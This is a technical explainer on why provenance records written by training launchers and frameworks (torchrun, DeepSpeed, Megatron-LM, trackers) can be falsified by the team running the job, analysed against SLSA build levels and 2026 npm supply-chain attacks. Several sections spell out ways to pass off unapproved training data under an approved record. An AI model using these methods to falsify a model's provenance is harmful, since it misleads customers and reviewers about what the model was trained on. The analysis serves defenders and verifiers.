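# Why provenance written by distributed training launchers and frameworks can be falsified by whoever runs the job

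## How a training job is started and what SLSA means by provenance

Provenance is a record of how an artifact came to be. For a machine learning model, the artifact is the set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a useful record would list the code that ran, the data it read, the settings and the machines. Large models train on many machines at once, and a launcher starts the same program on all of them. One example is torchrun, which comes with the machine learning library PyTorch. A training framework such as DeepSpeed or Megatron-LM then runs the training loop and saves the results. These tools record much of what they do in files that look a lot like provenance. How far an outsider can rely on those files depends on who could have changed them.

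A hash, or digest, is a short number computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the number, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches it. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message and that anyone with the matching public key can check, so it ties the message to the key and exposes later changes. Neither shows whether the message was true when it was signed. The Kubernetes project, which develops software for running containers, signs the container images it distributes. Its *One Signed Answer* (2026) explains that the signature shows that an image went through the official promotion process, but not how the image was built or from which source. Provenance is meant to supply that information.

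### From the queue to the checkpoint

Suppose a research team wants to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 8 machines with 8 Nvidia H100 GPUs each. The run takes 4.2 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. If each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic figure for an H100, the job lasts a little under two days.

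The team shares the cluster with others, so the job begins in a queue. On many research clusters, Slurm, an open-source scheduler, manages the queue. Slurm's *Quick Start User Guide* describes a central background program, slurmctld, on a management machine and another, slurmd, on every compute machine. The team submits a script and asks for 8 machines. Slurm holds the script until the machines are free, allocates them for a limited time, and runs the script on the first of them. The team can then start work on the allocated machines in any configuration, usually with srun, a command that starts a program on all of them together. Slurm does not automatically copy programs or data to the machines. Unless the team copies them over, they must already be on a local disk or a shared file system, and the script only points to them.

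At this stage, many clusters add a container, which is a packaged file system holding the libraries the job needs. The team normally chooses the container image and often builds it.

PyTorch's *torchrun (Elastic Launch)* (2021) recommends using the launcher, torchrun, as the command that starts a job under a manager such as Slurm, and running it with the same arguments on every machine. Here, the arguments specify 8 machines with 8 processes each and name the team's training script. On each machine, torchrun starts an agent, which starts 8 workers, one per GPU. The agents connect using a network address and a job identifier that the team passes on the command line, and each of the 64 workers gets a number from 0 to 63, called its rank. The agents then mostly monitor the workers. If a worker crashes, the agents stop all the workers and start them again, up to a limit that the team sets, and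 the ranks may change after a restart.

Training jobs save checkpoints so that they can resume after a restart. A checkpoint contains a copy of the weights and whatever else the job needs to resume. The launcher does not handle checkpoints. In the structure that PyTorch recommends, the team's own script loads the last checkpoint, loops over the dataset and saves new checkpoints as it goes. A framework like Megatron-LM supplies much of the code for this, but as a library that the script calls inside the same 64 workers. Each worker processes its share of the data, exchanges results with the others and updates the weights. The team hands over the last checkpoint as the finished model.

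The model comes with a record that lists an approved code commit (a fixed version of the source code, identified by a hash) and corpus A, a dataset that reviewers have cleared. Both entries are correct, since the workers ran that commit and read corpus A. But the job also read a small set of documents that nobody had approved, say 10 million tokens, or one ten-thousandth of the total. They may have come in through a second data path on the command line, which the team left out of the record, or through an extra file in a folder that still had corpus A's name. A customer who wants to deploy the model has only the weights and the record.

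### SLSA's build model

The most developed vocabulary for this kind of problem comes from ordinary software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard for protecting software on its way from source code to user. The current version is 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November 2025 as backwards compatible with 1.1. In late November 2026, SLSA's list of current work contained two draft additions, one on build environments and one on dependencies, but no successor to 1.2.

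The relevant part of SLSA is the Build Track, which covers the step from inputs to finished product. It was designed with compilers and packaging tools in mind, but its definitions also cover training. SLSA's *Build* defines an artifact as any immutable blob of data, including a directory of files, and a build as any process that turns input artifacts into output artifacts. A training run is therefore a build, since it turns code and a corpus into a directory of weights.

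SLSA describes a build in four steps:

1. A tenant requests a build by giving the platform a set of external parameters, for instance the address of a code repository.
2. The platform's control plane reads the parameters, fetches the first dependencies, sets up a build environment and starts execution inside it.
3. The tenant's steps run in that environment. They can do anything, including fetching further dependencies, and they produce the output.
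4. At Build Level 2 and above, the control plane issues provenance that describes the whole process.

The tenant is whoever defines the steps and the external parameters. SLSA calls this user "untrusted", meaning only that the guarantees must hold even if the tenant is dishonest or someone has stolen the tenant's password. The build platform is everything one must trust for the build to run faithfully, including hardware, people and organisations as well as software. The platform's control plane starts each build and produces the provenance. An administrator manages the control plane, and the tenant has no control over it.

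The build environment is where the tenant's steps run. On a laptop or a small build server, it is a single machine or container. For a distributed build, SLSA defines it as the collection of all the machines, containers and virtual machines that run steps, so a job has one build environment whether it runs on 8 machines or 8,000.

External parameters are literal values, while dependencies are artifacts. The commit identifier that the team types in is a parameter, and the code it refers to is a dependency. The path to corpus A is also a parameter, while the corpus itself and the unapproved documents are dependencies. The distinction matters because SLSA requires only a best effort at listing dependencies, even at its highest current level.

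Provenance, finally, is one kind of attestation, an authenticated statement about an artifact. It identifies the output by its hash, the subject digest, so that nobody can quietly attach the record of one file to another. How much the rest of it is worth depends on the Build Level, and SLSA sums up the three levels roughly as follows:

- **Level 1:** provenance exists, which helps to catch mistakes, but it is trivial to forge.
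- **Level 2:** a hosted platform generates and signs the provenance, so that forging it takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one.
- **Level 3:** the platform is hardened, so that forging the provenance means exploiting a vulnerability beyond the reach of most adversaries.

In the example, the customer is the verifier. A verifier confirms the signature, checks the artifact's hash against the subject digest, and compares the external parameters with the expected ones. SLSA describes an adversary who wants to disguise the parameters of a build. A build with parameters *P* would produce an output with hash *X*, a build with different parameters *P′* would produce one with hash *Y*, and the adversary wants provenance stating that *P* produced *Y*. Here *P* is the approved commit with corpus A alone, and *P′* is the same commit with the extra documents mixed in. The team ran *P′*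 and got *Y*, but recorded *P* as the parameters. When the customer hashes the weights, the result matches the digest, the one entry the team had every reason to record correctly. The customer has no *X* to compare with *Y* because nobody ran *P*.

### Where the launcher falls

The layers of the training job map onto the build model fairly cleanly, provided one asks at each layer who decides what runs there.

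| Layer | In the example | Who decides what runs | Place in SLSA's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | slurmctld, and slurmd on each machine | Cluster administrators | Control plane |
| Machines and containers | 8 machines with 64 GPUs | Administrators provide the machines, the team picks the image | Build environment |
| Launcher | torchrun, with one agent per machine | The team | Tenant's steps |
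| Script and framework | 64 workers | The team | Tenant's steps |
| Final checkpoint | The weights | | Output |

The launcher is on the tenant's side because the tenant starts it. Slurm runs torchrun as a line in a script that a user submitted, so the tenant could replace it with another launcher, a patched copy of torchrun, or its own program that prints the same log messages, and Slurm would run that instead. This is the default arrangement and the one that both tools' documentation describes, though an operator could start the launcher instead.

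Torchelastic is the part of PyTorch that restarts and resizes distributed jobs, and PyTorch's *Elastic Agent* (2021) calls its agent "the control plane of torchelastic". The agent does control the workers, but a control plane in SLSA's sense must also be outside the tenant's control. An agent that the tenant starts from their own container image doesn't meet that condition.

Under SLSA's rule about distributed builds, all eight machines belong to the same build environment, and the same tenant's code runs on each. One of them is usually where the agents meet and where the worker with rank 0 runs, but its records of the other seven still don't count as outside observation. If the logs of all 64 workers agree, that is good evidence against a crash or a misconfigured machine, but not against falsification by the team, because the team wrote the program that produced the logs.

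The table slightly simplifies the scheduler's position. Slurm's central program runs on a separate management machine, but slurmd runs on the compute machines alongside the tenant's code, where the operating system separates the platform's privileged account from the tenant's unprivileged one. If a cluster gives users administrator rights on their allocated machines, the tenant can tamper with slurmd too, and only the management machine is clearly outside the tenant's control.

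The mapping also has a gap at the fourth step. Slurm keeps records of jobs, and the sample record in its guide shows the user, the command's path, the working directory, the resources requested, and the start and end times. The sample does not list the data the job read or include a hash of what it produced, so it falls well short of provenance for a set of weights. In practice, the launcher, the framework and the training script supply the missing detail, so the account of the build comes from the third step, which the tenant controls.

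SLSA has a rule for a similar case, in which a build service lets users run build steps on their own machine, called a self-hosted runner. If the platform generates the provenance and only calls on the runner for individual tasks, the specification places no requirements on the runner. If the runner generates the provenance, all the requirements apply to the runner, and the platform that orchestrated the work is irrelevant. A launcher that writes provenance is like the runner in the second case, so a well-run Slurm installation above it does not make the provenance more credible.

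## What torchrun, DeepSpeed and Megatron record, and which process records it

Programs running under the team's own user account produce nearly all of a training job's identifiers, logs, configuration files and checkpoints. Slurm runs a script under the account of the person who submitted it. On Linux, a process normally passes its account to the processes it starts, so torchrun, its agents and all 64 workers in the example share that account, and it owns the files they save. A file's owner can change its contents, permissions and modification time.

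### torchrun

The agents on the eight machines first have to find each other, which PyTorch calls rendezvous. *Rendezvous* (2021) says that each agent contacts the address from the command line and waits until enough machines have joined. If the team has asked for seven to eight machines, the agents wait another 30 seconds after the seventh joins, in case the eighth is slow. If fewer than seven join within 10 minutes, the attempt fails. After the rendezvous, all the agents agree on which machines are taking part, and any that arrive later have to wait for the next round.

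The agents then share a key-value store, a small database that usually runs on one of the job's own machines. PyTorch's *api.py*, part of the agent's source code, shows how they use it to number the workers without any program outside the job taking part. Each agent writes to the store how many workers it will start. One agent adds up the entries and writes back a starting rank for each machine. In the example, the starting ranks are 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 56, so the fourth machine gets ranks 24 to 31.

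Each agent passes the results to its workers as environment variables, which are named text values that a process receives when it starts. RANK holds the worker's rank, LOCAL_RANK its number on its own machine, and WORLD_SIZE the total number of workers. The worker on the third GPU of the fourth machine gets a RANK of 26, a LOCAL_RANK of 2 and a WORLD_SIZE of 64. Each worker needs the correct values to connect to the others. Once it has connected, the script can overwrite the variables or log different numbers.

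The team chooses the run identifier, so it does not reliably tie a record to a particular job. Agents use it to recognise other members of the same job, so it only has to match across the eight machines. PyTorch's examples set it to a variable called JOB_ID, and a team might well put Slurm's job number there, but torchrun does not check it against the scheduler. According to PyTorch's *run.py*, the source code of the torchrun command, the identifier defaults to the word "none" if the team leaves it out, so unrelated jobs can easily share one. Most of torchrun's options can also come from environment variables, so even an accurate copy of the command line may not show all the settings.

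When a machine joins or leaves, the workers restart as they would after a crash, with new ranks and a new world size. If one of the eight machines fails and the team has allowed the job to run on seven, 56 workers resume from the last checkpoint, and rank 24 may now be on a different machine. The agent's restart count excludes restarts caused by a new machine joining, so a job that grows from seven machines to eight can finish with a count of zero even though its workers started twice.

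torchrun can also produce structured records called events. An event has a name, a source, a timestamp and further fields such as the run identifier, the host name, the state of the workers and the number of restarts. By default, PyTorch's *Events* (2021) sends them to a destination called "null", which discards them, so a team that wants to keep them has to choose another one. The source is either "agent" or "worker", but this is just a label. The agent itself creates the final events that carry the label "worker", and PyTorch's own usage example creates one in a few lines of Python.

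Even an event that nobody has falsified contains little about the training. One field holds the entry point, the program that the workers ran. torchrun normally starts a worker by running Python with the training script as an argument, so this field contains only the name of the Python interpreter. No field holds the script's arguments or version. The final success event is also easy to misread. According to a comment in an older version of PyTorch's launcher code, it means that the agent ran successfully, not that the workers did.

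The workers' printed messages go to the console, or to log files if the team asks for them. The team chooses the log folder and can replace the logging component with its own plug-in. PyTorch also lets the team write a template for the prefix of each log line, which can include the worker's rank and machine name. The team could instead type a fixed machine name into the template.

PyTorch's *Error Propagation* (2021) describes how crash reports pass from the workers through the agent to the scheduler. The agent gives each worker a path for an error file, and a worker that crashes with an unhandled error writes the details there. For an ordinary script, the worker writes this file only if the team has added a marker called "record" to the script's main function. The agent collects the files and passes on the error with the earliest timestamp. The workers write the timestamps as well as the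 error details, so a failure report that reaches the scheduler can consist entirely of a worker's text. PyTorch classes worker failures as "user errors" and agent failures as "platform errors", but in SLSA's terms the workers and the agent both belong to the tenant.

### DeepSpeed

DeepSpeed has its own launcher, which the team runs on one machine. According to DeepSpeed's *Getting Started*, the launcher reads a hostfile, a text file that lists each machine and its number of GPUs, then logs into the machines over SSH and starts the workers. This requires an account that can log in without a password, so the team can also log into every machine and change files there while the job runs. Where SSH is impractical, the team can run the launcher separately on each machine and give each one its own number.

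The hostfile lists the machines and GPUs the job may use, but the job may not use all of them, because the team can exclude whole machines or single GPUs on the command line. If the team doesn't specify a hostfile, DeepSpeed looks for one in a standard location, and if it finds none, it uses the local machine's GPUs.

A hostfile often starts as information from the scheduler. In instructions from ALCF, the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, the user copies the scheduler's list of allocated machines into a new file with one shell command and adds "slots=4" to each line with another. In an example from SkyPilot, a tool for running jobs on cloud services, the user's script writes the hostfile from environment variables. In both cases the platform supplies the machine names, but the user's commands write the file that DeepSpeed reads.

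DeepSpeed also copies environment variables to the other machines. By default, it copies those related to Python and to NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs. The team can add others in a file called .deepspeed_env, which DeepSpeed looks for in the current folder and the home directory. The team can also set an environment variable that specifies a different file.

These variables can change which code runs. PYTHONPATH, for instance, lists extra folders in which Python looks for libraries. The description of DeepSpeed's *fix environment variable export bug for MultiNodeRunner*, which fixes a problem with a different variable, quotes a log from August 2024. In the log, the launcher sets PYTHONPATH to a folder in a user's home directory on two servers, using pdsh, a tool that runs the same command on many machines. If such a folder contained a modified copy of a library, the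 job would run different code even though the commit and the configuration file were the approved ones.

The configuration file contains training settings. DeepSpeed's sample sets the batch size to 8, the optimizer (the method for updating the weights) to Adam and the learning rate, which scales each update, to 0.00015. It has no entry for the training data, because the team's script loads the data.

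When DeepSpeed saves a checkpoint, it stores the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the learning rate schedule. Every worker has to take part because each holds some of this state. The script supplies the folder, an identifier for the checkpoint and, optionally, a "client state" containing any other values the team wants to keep. In DeepSpeed's example, the identifier is the current loss (the model's prediction error), and the client state includes the number of training steps. Anyone who later looks up how long the model trained would therefore be relying on a number supplied by the script.

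### Megatron-LM

Megatron-LM's checkpoints come closest to provenance, because they contain the job's arguments along with the weights. In an older copy of the code, published with a language model as *yuyan-10b / megatron /checkpointing.py*, the workers save the arguments, the weights, the iteration count (the number of training steps so far) and the state of the random number generators. The arguments include the model's size, the learning rate and the paths to the data. The random state lets a resumed job continue the same sequence of random choices.

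In this version, only some of the workers write the checkpoint. If the team splits the model across the 8 GPUs of each machine, each of the 8 machines holds a full copy and trains it on different data. The copies are identical after every step, so the 8 workers on the first machine save the checkpoint for all 64. The checkpoint contains the arguments as those workers have them in memory.

To resume, Megatron reads the number of the latest checkpoint from a tracker file. It then restores the weights and other state from that checkpoint and continues counting from the stored iteration. epfLLM, a group at the Swiss university EPFL with its own version of Megatron, also lists a function that reads arguments from the checkpoint.

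The team can change most of this with a setting. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM documentation describes options for skipping the optimizer state or the random state when loading, and for choosing a checkpoint regardless of the tracker file. If Megatron finds no checkpoint, it starts from random weights unless the team has set it to stop. AMD's *Checkpoint management* lists switches that leave the optimizer state or the random state out of the checkpoint. NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package* describes a newer format that lets a job split the model across GPUs differently from the job that saved the checkpoint, so the layout in the final checkpoint may apply only to the last part of training.

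The same is true of the arguments, so the team could easily mislead readers without editing anything. With batches of 4 million tokens, the example run takes 25,000 steps, and the 10 million unapproved tokens would fill two and a half batches. The team could start the job with both data paths, let it read the extra documents during the first 1,000 steps, then stop it, remove the second path and resume. The final checkpoint would contain an iteration count of 25,000 and arguments that include only corpus A. Each value would be correct for the process that wrote it. The earlier checkpoints would still contain the second path, but teams routinely delete old checkpoints to save space.

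Editing the final checkpoint isn't hard either. A few lines of Python can load the arguments, replace a data path and save the file again. If someone changed the number of layers in the arguments, Megatron could not fit the weights into the model it builds from them. A false data path causes no such error, because loading the weights doesn't involve the training data. Published weights often come without the arguments anyway, because teams usually convert the weights to another format first and the arguments are lost in the conversion.

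### Hugging Face Trainer and experiment trackers

Many smaller projects use Trainer, a ready-made training loop in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Each of its checkpoints includes the training arguments, the random state and a text file with the step count and the losses so far. Trainer can also generate a model card, a page that describes the model and lists its settings and library versions. The rank 0 worker writes most of this, and anyone with access to the folder can change the text files in an ordinary editor.

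Experiment trackers such as Weights and Biases and MLflow record more about the code, to help teams explain differences between runs. The Weights and Biases client library, which runs as part of the training job, records the current Git commit, command, Python version, machine name and GPU type. It can also save uncommitted changes. MLflow stores the script name, user and commit as tags, and can record the job's hardware usage.

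The clients collect these details from inside the job. They read the commit from the repository that contains the script, even if Python loads some of the code from elsewhere. MLflow gets the user name from a Python function that checks environment variables such as LOGNAME before it queries the operating system, so setting LOGNAME changes the recorded name.

A hosted tracker stores the entries on a server that the team doesn't run, so the team cannot edit the database directly or easily change when an entry arrived. But the server gets the commit and the command only from the client, and the team can still change some entries later. Weights and Biases lets users update the configuration of a finished run. MLflow doesn't let users overwrite a parameter once a run has logged it, but it does let them change tags, including the commit tag. Many teams run MLflow on their own server or store its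 data in local files, and they can then edit everything.

### Who can change which record

If the team changes the batch size in DeepSpeed's configuration file before the run, the job uses the new batch size. The workers read the file when they start, so a later change affects only the record, unless the job restarts and reads the file again.

The table covers the main records. Every process in it runs under the team's account, except a hosted tracker's server. Cluster administrators can also change any file on the cluster's disks.

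| Record | Where the value comes from | What writes it | Where it is | How the team can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchrun run identifier | Command line or environment variable, otherwise "none" | Agent | Workers' environment, events, name of the log folder | Before: choose any text. During: restart with another. After: rename the folder |
| RANK, LOCAL_RANK, WORLD_SIZE | Agents' calculation at the rendezvous | Agent | Memory of each worker | Before: modify torchrun. During: overwrite the variables. After: edit logs that contain them |
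| torchrun events | Agent's own state, host name from the operating system | Agent | Nowhere by default, otherwise where the team chooses | Before: modify or switch off the handler. During: create extra events. After: edit the log |
| Worker logs and error files | Messages and errors from the script | Worker | Log folder | Before: change the script. During: write to the files. After: edit or delete them |
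| DeepSpeed hostfile and .deepspeed_env | Scheduler's list or the team's own entries | Team's shell command or script | Working folder or home directory | Before: changes the run too. During and after: edit the files |
| DeepSpeed configuration | Team | Text editor or script | Any folder the workers can read | Before: changes the run too. During and after: edit the file |
| DeepSpeed checkpoint | Training state, plus the script's client state | All workers | Folder that the script names | Before: change the script. During: pass in false values. After: load, edit and save again |
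| Megatron-LM checkpoint | Current arguments, iteration count, random state | In the older format, one worker for each part of the model | Checkpoint folder | Before: modify the code. During: resume with other arguments. After: load, edit and save again |
| Megatron-LM tracker file | Number of the last checkpoint | Worker with rank 0 | Checkpoint folder | Before: point the job to another folder. During and after: edit the file |
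| Trainer state and model card | Arguments, step count, losses | Mostly the worker with rank 0 | Checkpoint folder | Before: change the script. During and after: edit the files |
| Tracker metadata | Git repository, command line, operating system | Client in the job, then the tracker's server | Server's database or local files | Before: change the repository or variables. During: log other values. After: update some fields or delete the run |

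### What PyTorch assumes about the network

People outside the team may also be able to change these records, because the agents and workers do not check each other's identity. The *Security Policy* released with PyTorch 2.6 explains that PyTorch's distributed features are only for internal communication. For speed, they have no authorization protocol or encryption. They accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checks. Anyone who can reach the job over the network can therefore run code with the privileges of the user who started it, which are enough to edit every file the job has saved.

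The policy lists TCPStore, the usual key-value store for the rendezvous, as unprotected. On a cluster with an open internal network, another user who knew the store's address could in principle write false entries into it while the agents were assigning ranks. Teams can instead use etcd, a separate database, for the rendezvous. PyTorch connects to etcd without encryption by default, but teams can protect it with encryption and certificates. This would secure the list of participants, but not the messages the workers exchange during training.

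PyTorch does not regard any of this as a vulnerability. It expects the operator to keep strangers off the network, and others have accepted that position. Debian, a Linux distribution that includes PyTorch, lists a report of a way to run code through PyTorch's distributed features. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* calls the report a non-issue because PyTorch documents those features as internal. The documentation of vLLM, a program for running language models, repeats PyTorch's warnings and recommends isolating the network.

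The assumption makes sense for training, where all the workers belong to one team and checking every message would slow the job. But it also limits what the workers can verify about each other. The team could program each of the 64 workers to send rank 0 a hash of the documents it had read, and rank 0 could combine the hashes into one record. However, PyTorch provides no way for rank 0 to confirm which process sent a hash or whether that process had read the documents.

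## The view that these records are only the tenant's own statement

On a strict reading of SLSA, whatever a launcher or training framework records is only the tenant's own statement about the job. The statement may well be true. But a customer who doesn't already trust the team has no more reason to believe the record than an email from the team with the same contents. The argument has four premises:

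1. If a record is to hold up against a dishonest tenant, the platform's control plane must write each entry or check it.
2. The launcher, the framework and the training script are part of the tenant's steps.
3. The tenant can make those steps write anything.
4. A signature made inside the job doesn't help, because the tenant's steps can use the signing key.

It follows that the records are tenant-falsifiable, meaning that the tenant can make them false without breaking into the platform.

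### Who has to write the provenance

SLSA Level 1 requires provenance to identify the output by its hash and describe how the build produced it, but does not require the provenance to be authentic or accurate. A launcher record can qualify, but usually only after the team adds a hash of the finished weights, which torchrun's events and Megatron's saved arguments do not contain.

Level 2 requires "authentic" provenance, which means customers must be able to check that it came from the platform and that nobody has changed it since. SLSA recommends digitally signing it with a private key that only the component generating the provenance can access. The control plane must also generate the contents, using data from the platform. The platform needs some protection against tampering by tenants, but SLSA sets no minimum strength because this level is only meant to deter people who could lose their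 jobs or be sued for it.

Level 3 requires "unforgeable" provenance. The signing key must be in secure storage that only the platform's service account can access, and the machines that run the tenant's steps must not have access to it. The control plane must generate or verify every field. The list of external parameters must be complete, whereas Level 2 allows some to be missing.

Version 0.1 of SLSA, an early draft, called this last requirement "non-falsifiable" and stated that users of the build service cannot falsify the provenance. Version 1.2 requires only that provenance strongly resist forgery by tenants. The rules about keys and fields are almost the same in both versions, so the main change is that the newer name implies a weaker guarantee. The newer wording is more accurate, since a tenant who found a new way to break out of a container might still reach the key.

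A launcher record already fails at Level 2 because the tenant's program generates it. It would fail even if torchrun recorded every argument and hashed every file, since the tenant could run a modified copy of torchrun.

The team could claim that it and its launcher are the build platform, not a tenant, but the build would still not get past SLSA Level 1, because Level 2 requires a hosted platform. The basis for this claim would be that SLSA allows a platform to be anything from a hosted service to one person's workstation, and that the early draft includes a developer who builds software locally and is therefore also the platform's administrator. Even so, the claim wouldn't help the customer, who would have to trust the team as part of the platform.

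A company that trains models on its own cluster is a harder case, because it employs both the administrators and the training team. A separate control plane would protect the company against a dishonest researcher, and SLSA lists reducing insider risk as a reason to use the standard within one organisation. An outside customer gains less, because SLSA Level 3 does not cover malicious insiders at the platform, and the standard does not address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software. To that customer, the control plane's provenance is still the company's own statement, although falsifying it might require more people.

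### Three ways to falsify the example record

In SLSA's notation, the team ran *P′*, which produced the weights *Y*, but it wants provenance that pairs the approved parameters *P* with *h*(*Y*), the hash of *Y*.

The customer would reject any other pair. The honest pair, *P′* with *h*(*Y*), would fail because of its parameters. *P* with *h*(*X*), the hash an approved run would have given, would fail because the hash doesn't match the weights.

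According to SLSA, an adversary can either interfere with a legitimate build, whose provenance will still match the customer's expectations, or run an illegitimate build and falsify its provenance. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* has an example of falsified provenance that closely resembles a launcher record. The adversary controls the machine that both runs the build steps and generates the provenance. (SLSA calls this machine a build worker, which is different from a worker in a training job.) A malicious process on it gets the platform to claim that a package came from the repository good/my-package when it came from evil/my-package. SLSA's solution is for the control plane to generate and sign the provenance, while the machine only reports what it has produced.

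Suppose the team in the running example adds a small recording program to its job. When training ends, the program writes the commit, the data paths and the hash of the final checkpoint to a file, then signs the file with a key that the job can read. The team could falsify the record before, during or after the run.

Before the run, the team can give the launcher a false value. It could copy the unapproved documents into corpus A's folder and then start the job with the approved command. If the recording program takes the commit from an environment variable, the team could set it to the approved commit and run different code. Every program then works as designed. The launcher passes on the value it received, the recording program copies it into the file, and the signature is valid.

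The team can change a value in memory during the run. It could start the job with both data paths and let the workers open both datasets. Training no longer needs the list of paths after that, so a line of Python could remove the second path from the stored arguments, and later checkpoints would list only corpus A. This line doesn't have to be in the approved commit, because it could be in a modified library that Python loads from a folder listed in PYTHONPATH. If the recording program takes the data paths from the final checkpoint, it will sign the false list, and the signature will again be valid.

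A signature helps detect edits the team makes to the files after the run. If someone deletes the second path from the signed record, the signature no longer matches, and if someone edits the arguments inside a Megatron checkpoint, its hash no longer matches the one in the record. However, the job could read the signing key, so the team may have kept a copy, which it can use to sign the edited version. SLSA recommends signing methods that use a public log or a time-stamping service, which would show that the new signature was made after the job ended. A team that plans ahead can avoid this late signature by falsifying the value earlier.

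| When | What the team does | Signature made inside the job | Level 3 provenance from the control plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Adds documents to corpus A's folder | Valid | Valid, and may show only the folder's path |
| During | Deletes the second data path from memory | Valid | Valid, and lists both paths |
| After | Edits the record or the checkpoint | Invalid, unless the team signs again | Signature or hash no longer matches |

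Moving the record to the control plane would therefore defeat two of the three methods, but the extra file in the folder could still go unnoticed.

### What a signature from inside the job proves

A signature on an attestation shows only who created it, as SLSA points out. When the signing happens inside a job, the signature shows only that the attestation came from some program in that job that could use the key, which may not be the recording program.

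Modern signing services don't change this, although they remove the risk of someone stealing a long-lived key. On many build services, a job can request an identity token, a short-lived credential from the platform that identifies the project and job. Mishaev's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* describes how Sigstore, an open-source signing project, uses these tokens. Its certificate authority exchanges the token for a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, and a public log records every signature. If the team's cluster offered something similar, a customer could confirm that the signature came from the team's job and when it was made. The customer could then detect a record that a stranger had made or that the team had signed a week later, but not a false data path that the job itself had signed.

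Mishaev, a director of engineering at the software company GitLab, says a platform is not at Level 3 if an attacker who fully controls a build job can still produce a trusted attestation. The recording program fails this test even without an attacker, because the team already has full control of the job. In GitLab's approach, its central server generates the provenance after the job has finished, from the source, the commit and details of the machine, and signs it with a token that the job never has access to. Mishaev advises companies to make this change before restricting what a build can download, since otherwise they "harden the wrong boundary".

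Level 3 requires keeping the key out of the job, but that isn't enough if the team can still intervene while the job runs. In one SLSA example, a platform lets project owners log into the build environment over SSH to fix problems, and an adversary with an owner's account uses this access to alter a build in progress. To meet Level 3, the platform would have to include whatever the owner did over that connection in the external parameters, so that the customer could see it and reject the build. Many research clusters let users log into the machines they have been allocated, and DeepSpeed usually starts workers over SSH. A cluster aiming for Level 3 would have to block logins from outside the job or record them in full.

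### Malicious packages with valid provenance

Two attacks in 2026 produced malicious software with valid provenance. Both involved npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. npm can display provenance for packages that a project builds on GitHub's build service, GitHub Actions.

On May 11, attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that they published 84 versions in six minutes. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

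According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the attackers first proposed a change to TanStack's code. A misconfigured job on GitHub automatically ran the proposed code with the real project's privileges. The code placed malicious files in a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse. TanStack's official release job then loaded those files, which read the job's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish the packages, bypassing the job's own publishing step.

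The resulting provenance named the correct build service, repository and release job. A customer who compared these entries with the expected ones would have found nothing wrong. The two release runs had failed, and anyone monitoring the platform for packages from failed runs could have noticed within minutes. But the standard tools for verifying SLSA provenance do not check whether a run succeeded.

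Kurmi (2026), writing for StepSecurity, which detected the attack, described the packages as having valid Level 3 attestations, but SLSA puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2. That level does not require the platform to isolate builds from each other or to keep signing credentials away from the build steps. Level 3 requires both, and SLSA argues that a Level 3 platform would have prevented this attack. According to SLSA, customers trust each individual developer at Level 2 and the platform at Level 3. This is close to the strict argument's conclusion, even though it concerns provenance that is better protected than a launcher record.

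Level 3 offers less protection against the second attack. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that on June 1 attackers compromised at least 32 packages from the software company Red Hat, with about 80,000 downloads a week in total. They had taken over an employee's GitHub account and used it to add malicious commits without code review. They then started the official build jobs, which published the packages with valid provenance. The provenance was accurate because those jobs had built the packages.

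A perfectly isolated platform would also have recorded these builds accurately. SLSA advises verifiers to check that a commit belongs to an expected branch, and these commits would have failed that check because they were not connected to the projects' normal history. Provenance can therefore be useful even when an attacker controls the source code, but only if it identifies the exact commit and someone checks where the commit came from.

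Both groups of attackers first had to gain access to someone else's job. A training team already has access to its own, so it could produce a false record with much less effort. The attacks are not evidence that training teams do this. An established developer has customers and a reputation to lose, while the attackers were anonymous outsiders spreading malware.

### Fields that tenants may supply

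The premise that the control plane must write or check every entry is stricter than SLSA's own rules. The wording "generated or verified" allows a launcher to write part of the record. If the launcher reports a commit, for example, the control plane could fetch the code, compare the hash and include the launcher's value in the provenance. That entry would be as reliable as one the control plane had written.

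SLSA also lets tenants supply some fields without any check. These are the names and hashes of the outputs, plus any field that the provenance format does not require at Level 2. The only required fields are the build type, the external parameters and the identity of the platform. The optional ones include the start and end times, references to logs, and resolved dependencies (a list of the artifacts that the build fetched), which SLSA gives as an example of a field that a tenant may generate at Level 2. Level 3 keeps the same exceptions and adds no required fields, though SLSA does advise platforms to document which fields come from tenants.

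This gap is fairly small for ordinary software, because the most important input is the source code, which the external parameters normally identify. A model depends at least as much on its training data, which counts as a dependency. If the team adds a second data path on the command line, Level 3 provenance must record it. But if the team puts the extra documents in corpus A's folder, the parameters match the approved ones. Only the list of dependencies could reveal the documents, and that list may be incomplete and may come from the tenant. The model could therefore have valid Level 3 provenance despite the extra documents.

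A fourth level in the early draft would have covered this case. It required the tenant to declare every dependency in advance by a fixed reference, such as a hash. The control plane then had to fetch and check each one, and the build steps had to run without network access. The current standard stops at Level 3 and mentions these requirements only as possibilities for a future Level 4. A platform can still choose to hash the training data, but customers cannot infer from "Level 3" that it has.

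### The copying argument

SLSA lets tenants supply the hash of the output, even though that hash ties the whole record to a particular file. The early draft explains that this only allows a "bad" build to falsely claim that it produced a "good" artifact. Suppose a legitimate package has the hash abcdef, and a malicious build from another repository claims the same hash for its output. The customer rejects the malicious build's provenance because it lists the wrong repository, so the false hash does no harm.

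Later versions add a second reason, which is that the adversary could easily make the claim true. The malicious build could take the legitimate package as an input and copy it unchanged to its output, and it would then have produced an artifact with the hash abcdef. Checking the hash would therefore not protect a platform against this kind of false claim. The adversary would need a copy of the package, since it cannot be reconstructed from the hash alone, but SLSA does not treat an adversary who has only the hash as a problem.

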